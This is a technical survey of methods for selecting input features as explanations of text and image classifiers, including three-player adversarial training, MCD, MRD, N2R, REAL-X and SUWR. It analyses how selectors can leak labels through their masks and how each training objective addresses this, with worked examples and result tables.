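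In the human test, two people read appearance reviews with the selected words replaced by asterisks. They first guessed whether each review was positive or negative, then said whether the text gave them enough information to tell. With the selector of Lei and colleagues, they answered "unknown" in 43.5% of cases and guessed correctly in 63.5%. With the paper's selector, which was trained against a second predictor, they answered "unknown" in 54.0% and guessed correctly in 58.0%.

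This test changed both the selector's extra input and the opponent, so it doesn't isolate the opponent's effect. It also measures only what people notice. The trained opponent reached 73.6% on this selector's remainders, compared with 58.0% for people, so a text that seemed uninformative to a reader could still contain evidence a network could use.

Another experiment trained selectors on appearance reviews with a less even split between positive and negative. The method of Lei and colleagues tended to keep color words such as "dark-brown/black color" and reached 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a network that read the full text. The three-player method kept phrases such as "huge tan" and "thick lacing" and reached 80.4%. The paper interprets the color words as a code in which some colors stand for positive and others for negative. That is plausible, but color is also part of a beer's appearance,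 so some of these words may have been real evidence.

Training against an opponent can also add irrelevant words to an explanation. In one sentence, someone worked "for a software company" to pay off college loans, and the correct relation was between a product and its producer. The three-player method selected "working" and "loans" as well as the two nouns. The paper suggests that such words correlate with the relation in the data by chance. An opponent would use that correlation if the words were left unselected, so training encourages the selector to keep them. They may be faithful to the data in this narrow sense, but they do not help a reader understand the relation.

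### When the conditions cannot all hold

A selector that meets the theorem's conditions may not exist. Suppose five sentences of a review each state the rating and the selector may keep two. Whichever two it keeps, the other three still determine the rating, so the gap between the two parts is zero and no selector can reach a positive margin. Every selection that includes at least one of the five gets the same margin penalty, so training against the second predictor does not help the selector choose among them.

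With partial redundancy, the result depends on $h$. In the earlier example of two noisy copies of one bit, with a penalty of 0.2 per kept feature and $\lambda_g = 1$, the gap is 0.722 − 0.469 = 0.253 bits if the selector keeps only $X_1$. If it keeps both features, the opponent sees neither, and the gap is 1 − 0.364 = 0.636 bits.

| Kept features | Loss plus feature penalty | Total with $h = 0.3$ | Total with $h = 0.5$ |
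|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.669 | 0.716 | 0.916 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

At $h = 0.3$ the best selection is still $X_1$ alone, and the remainder predicts the answer with 80% accuracy. The opponent changes the selection only when $h$ is above about 0.35.

When the size limit is tight, training against an opponent can make the selected part less predictive. Suppose one sentence predicts the label with 90% accuracy and appears twice, another predicts it with 88% accuracy and appears once, and the selector may keep only one. Without an opponent, it keeps a copy of the more accurate sentence. With an opponent and $\lambda_g = 1$, the loss for that choice is $0.65 + h$ bits, because the remainder contains the other copy and the less accurate sentence. Keeping the less accurate sentence removes its evidence from the remainder and lowers the loss to $0.59 + h$ bits, so the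 selector keeps that one instead.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* seems to have run into this conflict on AskUbuntu, a task in which a model has to find earlier questions similar to a new one. Selectors kept 20% of each question, and performance was measured by mean average precision, where 100 is a perfect ranking. For the selector that first predicts the label, adding the opponent raised the score for the selected part from 45.1 to 48.6, but lowered the score for the remainder only from 49.3 to 48.4. The unselected words were therefore practically as useful as the selected ones. One reason the paper gives is that the questions contain more informative words than the selector can include. It also suggests that training may have stopped too early.

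### Adversarial Infidelity Learning

The methods above predict labels. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, apply an opponent to the explanation of an existing network, so the answer $y$ is that network's output. The selector receives the input together with this output and keeps a fixed number of features. A predictor learns to reproduce the output from the selected features, with loss $L_s$, and an opponent learns to do so from the others, with loss $L_u$. The selector minimizes $L_s - L_u$, which corresponds to maximizing

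$$I(Y;A) - I(Y;R).$$

There is no margin, so the selector always gains by making the remainder less informative.

Liang and colleagues also give a theorem that this training encourages the mask to be independent of the network's output. The proof considers only the opponent's part of the objective, and assumes that reducing the information in the remainder pushes both the remainder and the mask towards independence from the output. When the two losses have equal weight, the information in the mask cancels in the full objective, as shown above, so the selector neither gains nor loses by using a code. For images of digits, Liang and colleagues gave the opponent's loss a weight of only 0.001, so a code keeps almost all of its value to the selector.

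The implementation also departs from the formula for text and digits, where Liang and colleagues train the selector to make the opponent give the opposite of the network's answer rather than directly maximizing the opponent's loss. As the design of Carton and colleagues illustrates, an opponent can be misled even when the remainder still contains information about the answer.

An experiment on IMDB film reviews, in which the selector kept ten words, shows how much the opponent contributes by leaving it out. Each figure is the share of reviews where the prediction matched the original network's output on the full text.

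| Prediction | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| New predictor, ten selected words | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Original network, ten selected words | 78.3% | 98.5% |
| New predictor, remainder | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| Original network, remainder | 97.6% | 59.1% |

The first column is strong evidence of encoding. A new predictor could recover the network's output from the ten words almost every time, while the original network, which had not learned any code, often could not. When the opponent is included in training, the two predictors nearly agree, which rules out an arbitrary code as the main source of accuracy. Deleting the ten words also changed the network's answer in about 41% of reviews, compared with 17% for L2X, so by that measure these explanations are more faithful to the model than L2X's.

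But a subtler kind of encoding is still possible, because the selector has access to the network's output and can pick words from the review that suggest it, whether or not the network relied on them. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the selection keeps the word "terrible" from a review, although the word described the day. Both the original network and a new predictor would predict the same output from such words.

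The new predictor's accuracy on the remainder was also only two points lower than for L2X (81.8% versus 83.8%). On images, training against the opponent did not make the remainders clearly less informative than those of L2X. The table gives the same kind of agreement, always measured with new predictors.

| Data | L2X, selected part | L2X, remainder | Opponent method, selected part | Opponent method, remainder |
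|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Two types of clothing | 89.9% | 96.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Gorillas and zebras | 75% | 96% | 90% | 93% |

A few pixels cannot contain all the evidence in an image, so high remainder accuracy is expected. The figure for clothing is odd because it is higher than the figure for L2X. With one exception, the other methods Liang and colleagues tested left remainders with 94% to 97% agreement. The selector received the network's output as an input, so the shape of the gaps may have revealed that output.

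### A retrained opponent and the explained network

When the goal is to explain one particular network, a retrained opponent has the same drawback as remainder accuracy, since it tests whether any predictor could use the left-out features. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) illustrates this with images made of two identical halves. One classifier may use only the left half and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A selector trained against all possible classifiers has to mark both halves, including the half that a given classifier ignores.

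Żołna and colleagues want this result. They argue that in medical imaging, for example, an explanation should mark every part of the image that could influence the diagnosis. Their method trains a network to mark regions of a photograph so that classifiers trained on the rest become uncertain. The marked region failed to locate the object in 36.1% of images, compared with 53.5% for a version that used one fixed classifier.

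Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, also found that retraining the classifier improved localization. With losses on both the marked region and the rest, the localization error fell from 35.7% to 33.4%. They warn, however, that the retrained version may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier. Locating the object shows that the marks cover what people consider relevant, but a classifier may rely on the background instead.

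The same concern applies to Adversarial Infidelity Learning, although its target is the output of one network. If two features are copies of each other and the network uses only one, the selector still has to keep both. If it can keep only one, training doesn't favor the one the network uses.

### Unstable training

Training may never settle when two features are exact copies and the selector can keep only one. Suppose it keeps the first. The opponent learns to use the second, so the selector can raise the opponent's loss by keeping the second instead. The opponent then learns to use the first, and the selector switches back. This cycle can continue even though each network improves against the current version of the other.

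Żołna and colleagues store earlier versions of the classifier and train the selector against the newest version half of the time and a random older one otherwise. In the example, the selector would then be trained against classifiers that use either copy and would gain little by switching. They also reward the selector for making the classifier uncertain instead of wrong. When they rewarded errors in preliminary experiments, the masks contained artifacts that could push the prediction to a similar class, for example from one breed of dog to another.

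On AskUbuntu, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* needed three stages of training. It first trained a classifier on full texts, then held it fixed as both predictor and opponent while the selector learned, and finally trained all the networks together. One reason was that the selector at first gave almost every word a probability below one half. Random draws during training still kept some words, but evaluation kept only words above one half, so none were selected. The validation score therefore could not show when the predictor began to overfit.

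*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), by some of the same researchers, describes a related method that uses six players to find evidence both for and against a label. It too replaces the standard adversarial loss, because other forms trained more stably.

Later researchers have mostly used the three-player method as a baseline. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) still compared it with newer methods on five text data sets. The results of such comparisons can depend on the training technique as well as on the opposing predictor. In *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021), for example, both versions of the three-player method learned from randomly drawn masks, while the other methods used an approximate gradient through the mask. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) objects that a third network makes the model considerably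 more complex and its training slower or more complicated.

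## Training objectives that score the remainder instead of the selection

The three-player method keeps the usual reward for a predictive selection and adds a term for the remainder. Wei Liu and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology think the usual reward is flawed because it also favors text that merely correlates with the label. A beer that tastes good often looks good too, so comments on its taste help predict the appearance rating without being the reason for it. Between 2023 and 2025, the group proposed three objectives to replace the usual one.

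### Minimum conditional dependence

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a causal model of beer reviews. Good brands tend to both taste and smell good, so comments on taste correlate with the smell rating. But once the comments on smell are known, the comments on taste add no information about that rating. The paper proves more generally that the selected part contains every direct cause of the label exactly when it "d-separates" the remainder from the label, meaning it blocks every path between them in the causal graph. The proof assumes that the label does not influence any feature.

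They therefore look for a selected part $A$ that makes the label $Y$ depend as little as possible on the remainder $R$. They call this criterion minimum conditional dependence, or MCD:

$$\min_A\ \mathcal{C}(Y, R \mid A).$$

Any measure of dependence can serve as $\mathcal{C}$. If the label $Y$ is independent of the remainder $R$ given the selection $A$, then $A$ gives the same label probabilities as the whole text $X$. Liu and colleagues therefore use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, $D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid A)\big)$.

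1. The selector picks $A$ from the text.
2. One predictor estimates the label from the whole text and again from $A$, and learns to lower its loss on both. The selector gets no signal from these losses.
3. With the predictor frozen, the selector learns to lower the divergence between the two predictions, plus penalties for missing a target length and for fragmentation.

In the ideal case, this is the usual objective in another form. The selector computes $A$ from $X$, so the earlier chain rule applies, and the average divergence is

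$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid A)\big)\big] = I(Y;X \mid A) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;A).$$

The selection with the lowest divergence is therefore also the one with the highest $I(Y;A)$. With unlimited data and perfect predictors, MCD ranks all selections the same way the usual objective does. A comment on taste still scores better than an uninformative phrase, and mask encoding still works. For example, the code with first and last words reduces the divergence to zero.

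The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the algorithm tests only whether the label is independent of the remainder, which can be true even when the selected part lacks a direct cause. That code is one example. Another is a pair of sentences that each state the rating, since either one makes the other redundant even if both influenced the label.

### Where the gains come from

When selectors kept about 10% of each beer review, MCD's selections for aroma agreed with annotators with an F1 score of 65.8, compared with 52.1 for FR, a 2022 method whose selector and predictor share part of their network. But the two methods predicted the label from the selected words with nearly the same accuracy (87.5% for MCD and 87.7% for FR).

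MCD's lead over the standard method of Lei and colleagues was larger still, but most of it came from a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues took the baseline figures from an earlier paper. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, give much higher figures for the same method on the same kind of data. (MMI stands for maximum mutual information, the usual objective.)

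| Beer reviews, about 10% kept | Standard method, F1 given in 2023 | Standard method, F1 given in 2024 | MCD, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 23.6 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| Aroma | 37.6 | 43.5 | 65.8 |
| Palate | 24.0 | 52.4 | 53.1 |

Across all three aspects and three lengths (10%, 20% and 30%), MCD's average lead falls from 30.8 points to 7.0 with the newer figures.

The two objectives have the same optimum, so the remaining gain must come from estimation or from how training proceeds. MCD differs from the standard method in two main ways.

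With the predictor frozen, the divergence that trains the selector equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy of the prediction from $A$ measured against the prediction from the whole text. The standard method measures this cross-entropy against the label instead. If the whole-text prediction is correct, both versions have the same average, even when the predictor does badly on selected parts. But MCD's training signal is less noisy, because the whole-text prediction gives the probability of every outcome, while a label is a single outcome.

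The predictor also trains on whole texts, so it learns to use sentences that the selector has not yet chosen, which should make interlocking less likely.

Liu and colleagues also argue that correlated text creates local optima in training, where the predictor relies too heavily on a correlation and misleads the selector. They say MCD learns faster because it avoids many of these optima. The 2024 figures support the idea that training can get stuck. For aroma, the standard method's F1 score had a standard deviation of 21.7 over five runs, about what you would get if four runs scored near 54 and one scored near zero.

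A separate experiment on palate reviews tested mask encoding. Before the main training, Liu and colleagues trained the selector alone to keep the first token of positive reviews and drop it from negative ones, until it did so correctly in roughly 65%, 70% or 75% of cases. As this initial bias grew, the standard method's F1 score fell from 42.7 to 10.8 and then 8.8, while its accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.6%. MCD's F1 score stayed between 61 and 63. The criterion can't explain this result, since a perfect code would satisfy it too. The predictor's training on whole texts may explain it, because the first token is present in every whole text, whatever the label.

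The results also depend on the network. On beer reviews with weaker correlations between aspects, FR scored 82.8 and MCD 80.1 with small recurrent networks. With BERT, a larger pretrained language model, FR fell to 29.8 while MCD reached 87.1. Liu and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to training settings. None of their comparisons changes only the selector's target or only the predictor's training data, so they do not show which matters more.

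### Maximizing the remaining discrepancy

The 2024 paper acknowledges that correlated features can still compete with causal ones under MCD. Researchers could add a penalty for correlated features to the usual objective, but Liu and colleagues argue that its weight is hard to set. If the weight is too small, correlated text still beats noise, and if it is too large, the penalty drowns out the difference between noise and real evidence. Their alternative, maximizing the remaining discrepancy (MRD), compares the whole text with the remainder and gives the selector no reward for a predictive selection:

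$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid R)\big)\big] = \max\ \big[I(Y;X) - I(Y;R)\big].$$

Because $I(Y;X)$ is fixed, this amounts to minimizing $I(Y;R)$, the quantity that the usual objective leaves free. (The paper also writes the divergence in the opposite order, which does not reduce to mutual information. The algorithm uses the order shown here.)

If the selector picks only noise, or only text that correlates with the label without directly causing it, the direct causes all stay in the remainder. The remainder then gives the same label probabilities as the whole text, so the discrepancy is zero. The selector can raise the discrepancy only by selecting a direct cause, which removes it from the remainder.

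An example that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate correlation can test this claim. Brand quality is a fair bit, and the comments on appearance and on taste each match it with probability 0.9. The appearance rating matches the comment on appearance with probability 0.9, and it matches the comment on taste with probability 0.756. With an irrelevant phrase added as noise, the criteria give these values in bits:

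| Selected part | $I(Y;A)$, usual objective (high is better) | MCD divergence (low is better) | MRD discrepancy (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Appearance | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Appearance and noise | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Appearance and taste | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |

The claim holds when the selector may keep only one feature. Taste and noise then get the same MRD score, although taste scores better under the usual objective.

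But once the selector has picked appearance, adding taste to the selection raises the MRD discrepancy by 0.198 bits, while adding noise does not change it. Taste predicts the rating on its own, so leaving it in the remainder keeps the remainder informative. MRD therefore treats correlated text like noise only while the remainder still contains the cause. If the target length exceeds the length of the relevant passage, the selector should fill the extra space with correlated text. The usual objective instead prefers taste to noise before the selector has found the cause, and treats them equally afterwards.

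### Causes, effects and missing evidence

The claim also depends on the direction of cause and effect. In the beer model of Chang and colleagues, the smell sentence helps cause the rating, and the rating affects the sentence on overall impression. If the selector keeps one sentence, the MRD discrepancy is 0.132 bits for either of these and zero for palate. MRD thus treats palate as noise, but can't distinguish the cause of the rating from its effect.

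The group's causal model excludes such effects. The 2023 paper argues that this is reasonable for most real data because annotators read a text before labelling it, but concedes that it fails for some artificial data, such as images edited according to their label. In the beer data, however, the same person wrote the review and gave the rating, and both reflect that person's impression of the beer. The comments on smell may not fully convey this impression, and the sentence on overall impression may add to them.

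MRD can also favor a selection that is not sufficient. In the earlier example of two coin tosses that either match or differ, keeping one toss raises the discrepancy to its maximum of 1 bit, although neither toss alone gives any information about the label. Any penalty on length then discourages the selector from adding the second toss, even though the two together determine the label. If two sentences each state the rating, removing only one leaves the discrepancy at zero, so MRD scores real evidence the same as noise until the selector removes both.

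Mask encoding is harder under MRD, because a predictor that receives the remainder can also read the code from the blanks. The code that uses first and last words gives a discrepancy of zero, the worst possible score. But a selection that hides a switch still gets the best score, as it does under ROAR.

Another weakness of this training procedure is that the selector can improve its score while leaving evidence in the remainder. The predictor learns from whole texts and remainders, while the selector is trained to make the predictor's outputs for the two diverge. This divergence keeps growing as the predictor becomes more confidently wrong about the remainder, so the selector can gain by causing errors. A perfect predictor would prevent this, but a real one may not. Carton and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding uncertainty instead of error.

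Liu and colleagues tested MRD on three aspects of beer reviews and three of hotel reviews, each with selections of about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text. MRD had the highest F1 score in 17 of the 18 settings. The largest gain over MCD was 10.4 points, for the palate aspect with 10% of the text selected, but in 11 settings the gain was below two points. Standard deviations over five runs were mostly between 0.3 and 2 points, so many of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

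The predictor never trains on the selected words, and the paper doesn't report how well those words predict the label. It also doesn't report a new predictor's accuracy on the remainder, which would have tested MRD's goal. Agreement with annotators measures both only indirectly.

### Selecting what the network responds to

*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem with the usual objective. Once the selector has found part of the evidence, the rest adds little information, so the objective gives little reward for finding it.

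To measure this effect, they took predictors that had already completed standard training and gave them the passages that annotators had marked. They replaced some of the marked words with random words from the same text and gradually reduced the share replaced. In aroma reviews, once over 60% of the marked words were left in place, the loss fell more slowly, but the norm (length) of the vector in which the predictor's encoder summarizes its input grew faster.

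Their method, N2R ("norm to rationale"), uses this norm to train the selector. The predictor first learns to predict the label from the selected part, without changing the selector. The selector then learns to minimize

$$-\log \lVert \mathrm{Enc}(A) \rVert_2,$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}(A)$ is the vector that the encoder produces, again subject to the penalties on length and fragmentation. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weights usually respond strongly to only some directions in the input space. Inputs with features the network has learned tend to lie along these directions and produce long vectors, whereas unfamiliar inputs produce vectors close to zero.

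Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single layer that turns four input numbers into three outputs: the first number, the sum of the first two, and the sum of the first three. The fourth number has no effect. The input $[1,0,0,0]$ therefore gives $[1,1,1]$, with norm $\sqrt{3}$, while $[0,0,0,1]$ gives zero.

The norm is an imperfect guide. In the same layer, the input $[0,0,1,0]$ gives $[0,0,1]$, with norm 1, but this input does not affect the prediction if the output layer uses only the first number. Inputs can also cancel each other. Both $[1,0,0,0]$ and $[-1,0,0,0]$ give vectors of norm $\sqrt{3}$, but their sum gives zero. If positive and negative remarks in a review cancel in this way, selecting both can lower the norm even though the network uses both.

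Liu and colleagues also derive that the norm should grow in proportion to the share of real evidence in the selection. They assume that every informative dimension contributes equally, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

The table compares what the criteria ask of the selector and which inputs the predictor trains on.

| Criterion | Selector's goal with perfect predictors | Predictor trains on | Score for a perfect mask code |
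|---|---|---|---|
| Usual objective | Maximize $I(Y;A)$ | Selected parts | Best possible |
| MCD | Maximize $I(Y;A)$ | Whole texts and selected parts | Best possible |
| MRD | Minimize $I(Y;R)$ | Whole texts and remainders | Worst possible |
| N2R | Maximize the encoder's response to $A$ | Selected parts | Depends on the encoder |

N2R's predictor trains only on selected parts, so it may never learn to respond to evidence that the selector initially leaves out, and interlocking remains possible. Liu and colleagues note that the norm also gives the selector only a weak signal early in training. They also tested combining N2R with the usual loss, which gives a stronger signal at that stage.

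| Data, about 15% kept | Standard method, F1 | N2R, F1 | N2R with usual loss, F1 | Standard method, accuracy | N2R, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 78.2% | 82.3% |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 | 81.7% | 86.9% |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 | 97.2% | 97.4% |

N2R doesn't directly reward the selector for accurate predictions, yet it was more accurate than the standard method on all four data sets. This suggests that standard training on the beer reviews failed to find the best selections under its own objective. The accuracies on the hotel data are too close to support the same conclusion.

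The beer data are only a limited test of correlated features. The training sets are the same size as the filtered ones in the 2023 paper, which had weaker correlations between aspects. Bird photographs provide another test, because water in the background can indicate that a bird is a waterbird. On these photographs, N2R raised the F1 score from 35.0 to 49.1 and accuracy from 81.3% to 86.5%. In one example, the standard method marked a small part of the bird and a large area of water, while N2R marked the whole bird.

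Liu and colleagues also compared N2R with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, which they fine-tuned on labels. Llama scored lower than N2R for appearance (60.2) and aroma (59.8), higher for hotel service (53.3), and almost the same for hotel cleanliness. Because of Llama's size and age, these results give little evidence of how N2R compares with newer language models.

These scores measure agreement with annotators, but N2R is supposed to find the parts of the input that the network uses. Researchers could test that directly by deleting the selected words from the trained predictor's inputs and measuring how much its output changes.

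## Training the predictor separately and limiting what the selector sees

A mask code works only if the selector can infer the answer from the full input and the predictor has learned what each mask stands for. REAL-X (Jethani et al., 2021) stops the predictor from learning the code, while SUWR (Oosterhuis et al., 2024) keeps the selector from using any feature that the explanation leaves out.

### How REAL-X works

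REAL-X has the usual selector $s$ and predictor $f$, but the predictor trains on random masks. For each training input, a coin toss per feature decides whether to keep it, which gives a random mask $r$. The predictor learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log f(y \mid x \odot r)\big],$$

while the selector learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim s(x)}\big[\log f(y \mid x \odot m) - \lambda \lVert m \rVert\big].$$

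The selector's objective is the usual one with its sign reversed. But the predictor no longer adapts to the selector's masks.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictor learns $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the answer given only the kept values.

1. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ possible masks, and the coin tosses make them all equally likely. The predictor's objective is therefore an average of $2^d$ terms, one for each set of features $S$.
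2. The coin tosses don't depend on the input or the answer, so knowing the mask does not change the probability of any answer. The best prediction for each set is therefore $p(y \mid x_S)$.
3. The blanks show the predictor which set it has received, so it can make the best prediction for every set at once.

A selector might keep the first word of negative reviews and the last word of positive ones. Random masks keep the first word equally often in both kinds of review, so a predictor trained on them doesn't learn to infer the label from which position was kept. If the first word is "The", the prediction stays close to 50%, and the selector has to keep better evidence.

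The published algorithm trains both networks in the same loop but never uses the selector's masks to update the predictor. Jethani and colleagues also tried training the predictor fully before the selector and got about the same results.

### Results for REAL-X

One test used synthetic data like that described earlier, where a switch decides whether the answer depends on two of the ten other features or on a different four. The table includes BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X that uses the same optimization method. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

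| Method | Inputs where it kept the switch | Relevant features found | Irrelevant share of selection | AUROC, own predictor | AUROC, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 98.4% | 10.7% | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 84.7% | 1.3% | 0.799 | 0.762 |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 0.803 | 0.740 |
| L2X | 24.3% | 78.5% | 22.0% | 0.752 | 0.742 |

REAL-X kept the switch every time on this data set and two similar ones. BASE-X usually left it out, so the improvement comes from the random masks, not the optimization method. However, REAL-X also kept more irrelevant features, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to its predictor having to work with random selections.

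On handwritten digits, REAL-X's own predictor was 93.8% accurate on REAL-X's selections, and EVAL-X was 86.7% accurate on the same selections. EVAL-X was only 56.9% accurate on BASE-X's selections. This comparison favors REAL-X because EVAL-X is trained the same way as REAL-X's predictor. With perfect training the two would agree, so the seven-point gap between them is surprising. REAL-X's selector had probably learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor.

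Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). The ranking did not account for information left in the rest of the image.

### The cost of predicting from any set of features

REAL-X's predictor has to handle every possible set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature, reaching 2,048 for eleven features. In the earlier check by Jethani and colleagues, separate models for each set gave AUROCs 0.011 to 0.027 higher than EVAL-X did for the same selections on the data in the table. On the other two data sets, the difference was at most 0.005.

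A 784-pixel image has about $10^{236}$ possible sets of pixels, so training covers almost none of them. The coin tosses also produce mostly large sets, averaging 392 pixels with a standard deviation of 14. A selection of 50 pixels is more than 24 standard deviations below that average, so the predictor practically never trains on selections as small as a reader would want.

Ellinson and colleagues reran REAL-X and found that a typical run on the synthetic data took 76 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for L2X and 79 minutes for INVASE. They also tested it on highly correlated features from credit card records, such as bills from consecutive months, using artificial labels so that the relevant features were known. REAL-X identified the relevant features less well than INVASE on five of six data sets. On the three data sets without a switch, REAL-X had F1 scores of 86, 59 and 69, while INVASE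 scored 99 or 100.

### What the selector can still leak

An accurate predictor does not prevent every leak, because REAL-X's selector still has access to the whole input. Suppose, for example, that the predictor has learned the exact probabilities in the earlier example of two noisy copies, and that each kept feature adds a penalty of 0.2 bits. The table gives the selector's expected loss, including the penalty.

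| Input | Share of inputs | Keep nothing | Keep $X_1$ | Keep $X_2$ | Keep both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features agree | 74% | 1.000 | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.579 |
| Features disagree | 26% | 1.000 | 1.327 | 1.907 | 1.290 |

The best selector keeps $X_1$ when the features agree and keeps nothing when they disagree. Its average loss is 0.584 bits, compared with 0.669 for always keeping $X_1$. But a reader who knows this rule and sees that $X_1$ was kept can infer that $X_2$ agrees, which raises the probability that $X_1$ is right from 90% to 97%. The selection therefore leaks information about both the answer and the left-out feature. The predictor does not use this information and still outputs 90%, but the explanation omits $X_1$ whenever $X_2$ contradicts it.

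The two experiments described earlier fit this result. Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X left the switch out of its selection when it could keep only one image patch, and Oosterhuis and colleagues measured errors lower than any selector could achieve without leakage.

Such leaks can look like good evidence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews that use nothing from the model except its predicted labels. With ten tokens (words or parts of words) per review, EVAL-X still reached 83.7% accuracy. REAL-X trains its predictor the same way, so its selector could also gain from leaking labels through its choice of tokens.

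Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless list REAL-X as a method that avoids leakage, by which they mean that the predictor cannot exploit the pattern of blanks. They tested this with switches, which REAL-X always found. Oosterhuis and colleagues also require that no left-out value influence the selection, which REAL-X does not guarantee.

### A linear program for small problems

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose two methods that do guarantee it. One directly calculates the best selector without leakage, but it requires a finite number of possible inputs with known probabilities. The best prediction for each masked input can then be calculated by averaging, which leaves only the selector to find.

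The calculation uses one unknown, $\theta$, for each distinct masked input, which is the probability that the selector produces that masked input from a full input consistent with it. Full inputs that look the same after masking share the same $\theta$, so the left-out values cannot influence it.

Take the earlier example in which the answer is the sum of two bits. Each bit can be 0, 1 or blank (written $\varnothing$), which makes nine unknowns. For every full input, the probabilities of the possible selections must add up to 1. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, this means

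$$\theta_{\varnothing\varnothing} + \theta_{1\varnothing} + \theta_{\varnothing 0} + \theta_{10} = 1.$$

The leaky selector from that example keeps only $x_1$ when both bits are 1, so $\theta_{1\varnothing}$ must be 1. For the input 1, 0, it keeps only $x_2$, so $\theta_{\varnothing 0}$ must also be 1. The sum would then be at least 2, so the constraint rules this selector out.

The expected loss is a weighted sum of the unknowns,

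$$\sum_i c_i \theta_i, \qquad c_i = \sum_{x \text{ matching } i} p(x)\big(\text{expected prediction loss} + \lambda \lVert m_i \rVert\big),$$

where $m_i$ is the mask of masked input $i$. Minimizing such a sum under linear constraints is a linear program, a standard problem that existing software can solve. Repeating the calculation for different values of $\lambda$ gives the lowest error possible without leakage for each average number of kept features. This is the limit behind the leakage test described earlier.

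With $d$ binary features there are $3^d$ unknowns and $2^d$ constraints. The ten features in the test give 59,049 unknowns and 1,024 constraints. Twenty features would give about 3.5 billion unknowns.

### Revealing features one at a time

SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion", is the method for larger problems. It starts with every feature hidden and works in rounds.

1. From the values revealed so far, the selector calculates a probability of stopping, and a random draw decides whether to stop.
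2. If the process continues, the selector uses the same values to choose one or more new features.
3. SUWR reveals these features and adds them to the mask. It never removes a feature from the mask.
4. When the process stops, or after a fixed maximum of $T$ rounds, the predictor makes its prediction from the revealed values.

In the earlier example with a hidden switch, the bit $c$ determines whether the answer follows $a$ or $b$, and the answer matches that bit 90% of the time. Suppose the input is $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$.

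- In the first round, nothing is revealed, so the selector has to treat every input alike. A well-trained selector chooses $c$.
- In the second round, the selector has the value $c = 1$ and chooses $a$. If $c$ had been 0, it would have chosen $b$.
- In the third round, the selector stops, because $b$ would add nothing. The predictor gives the answer 1 a probability of 0.9.

Changing $b$ would not affect any of these steps. The explanation consists of $c$ and $a$, and SUWR can't hide the switch afterwards because $c$ has to stay in the mask.

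The next table compares the best selections under the three kinds of training for different penalties in bits, assuming perfect predictors.

| Training | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | One feature or none, as a code | One feature or none, as a code | One feature or none, as a code |
| REAL-X | Switch and relevant bit | Relevant bit, switch hidden | Relevant bit, switch hidden |
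| SUWR | Switch and relevant bit | Switch and relevant bit | Nothing |

At the lowest penalty, REAL-X can do equally well by keeping $a$ and $b$ when they are equal. REAL-X starts to hide the switch when the penalty exceeds 0.168 bits. SUWR shows the switch up to a penalty of 0.266 bits and keeps nothing above that.

### Why SUWR cannot leak

The proof is by induction on the rounds. The mask starts empty for every input. To reach a larger mask, SUWR must first reach a smaller one, continue rather than stop, and select the missing features. The probability of each step depends only on values in the smaller mask, which are also in the larger one. The probability of stopping depends only on values in the final mask. The probability of a complete selection therefore depends only on the values it contains, which is the condition that rules out both label leakage and feature leakage.

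A left-out feature therefore does not influence the prediction, not even through the mask, so the selector and predictor can safely train together. During training, SUWR draws a full sequence of $T$ rounds and weights the loss after each round by the probability of stopping there.

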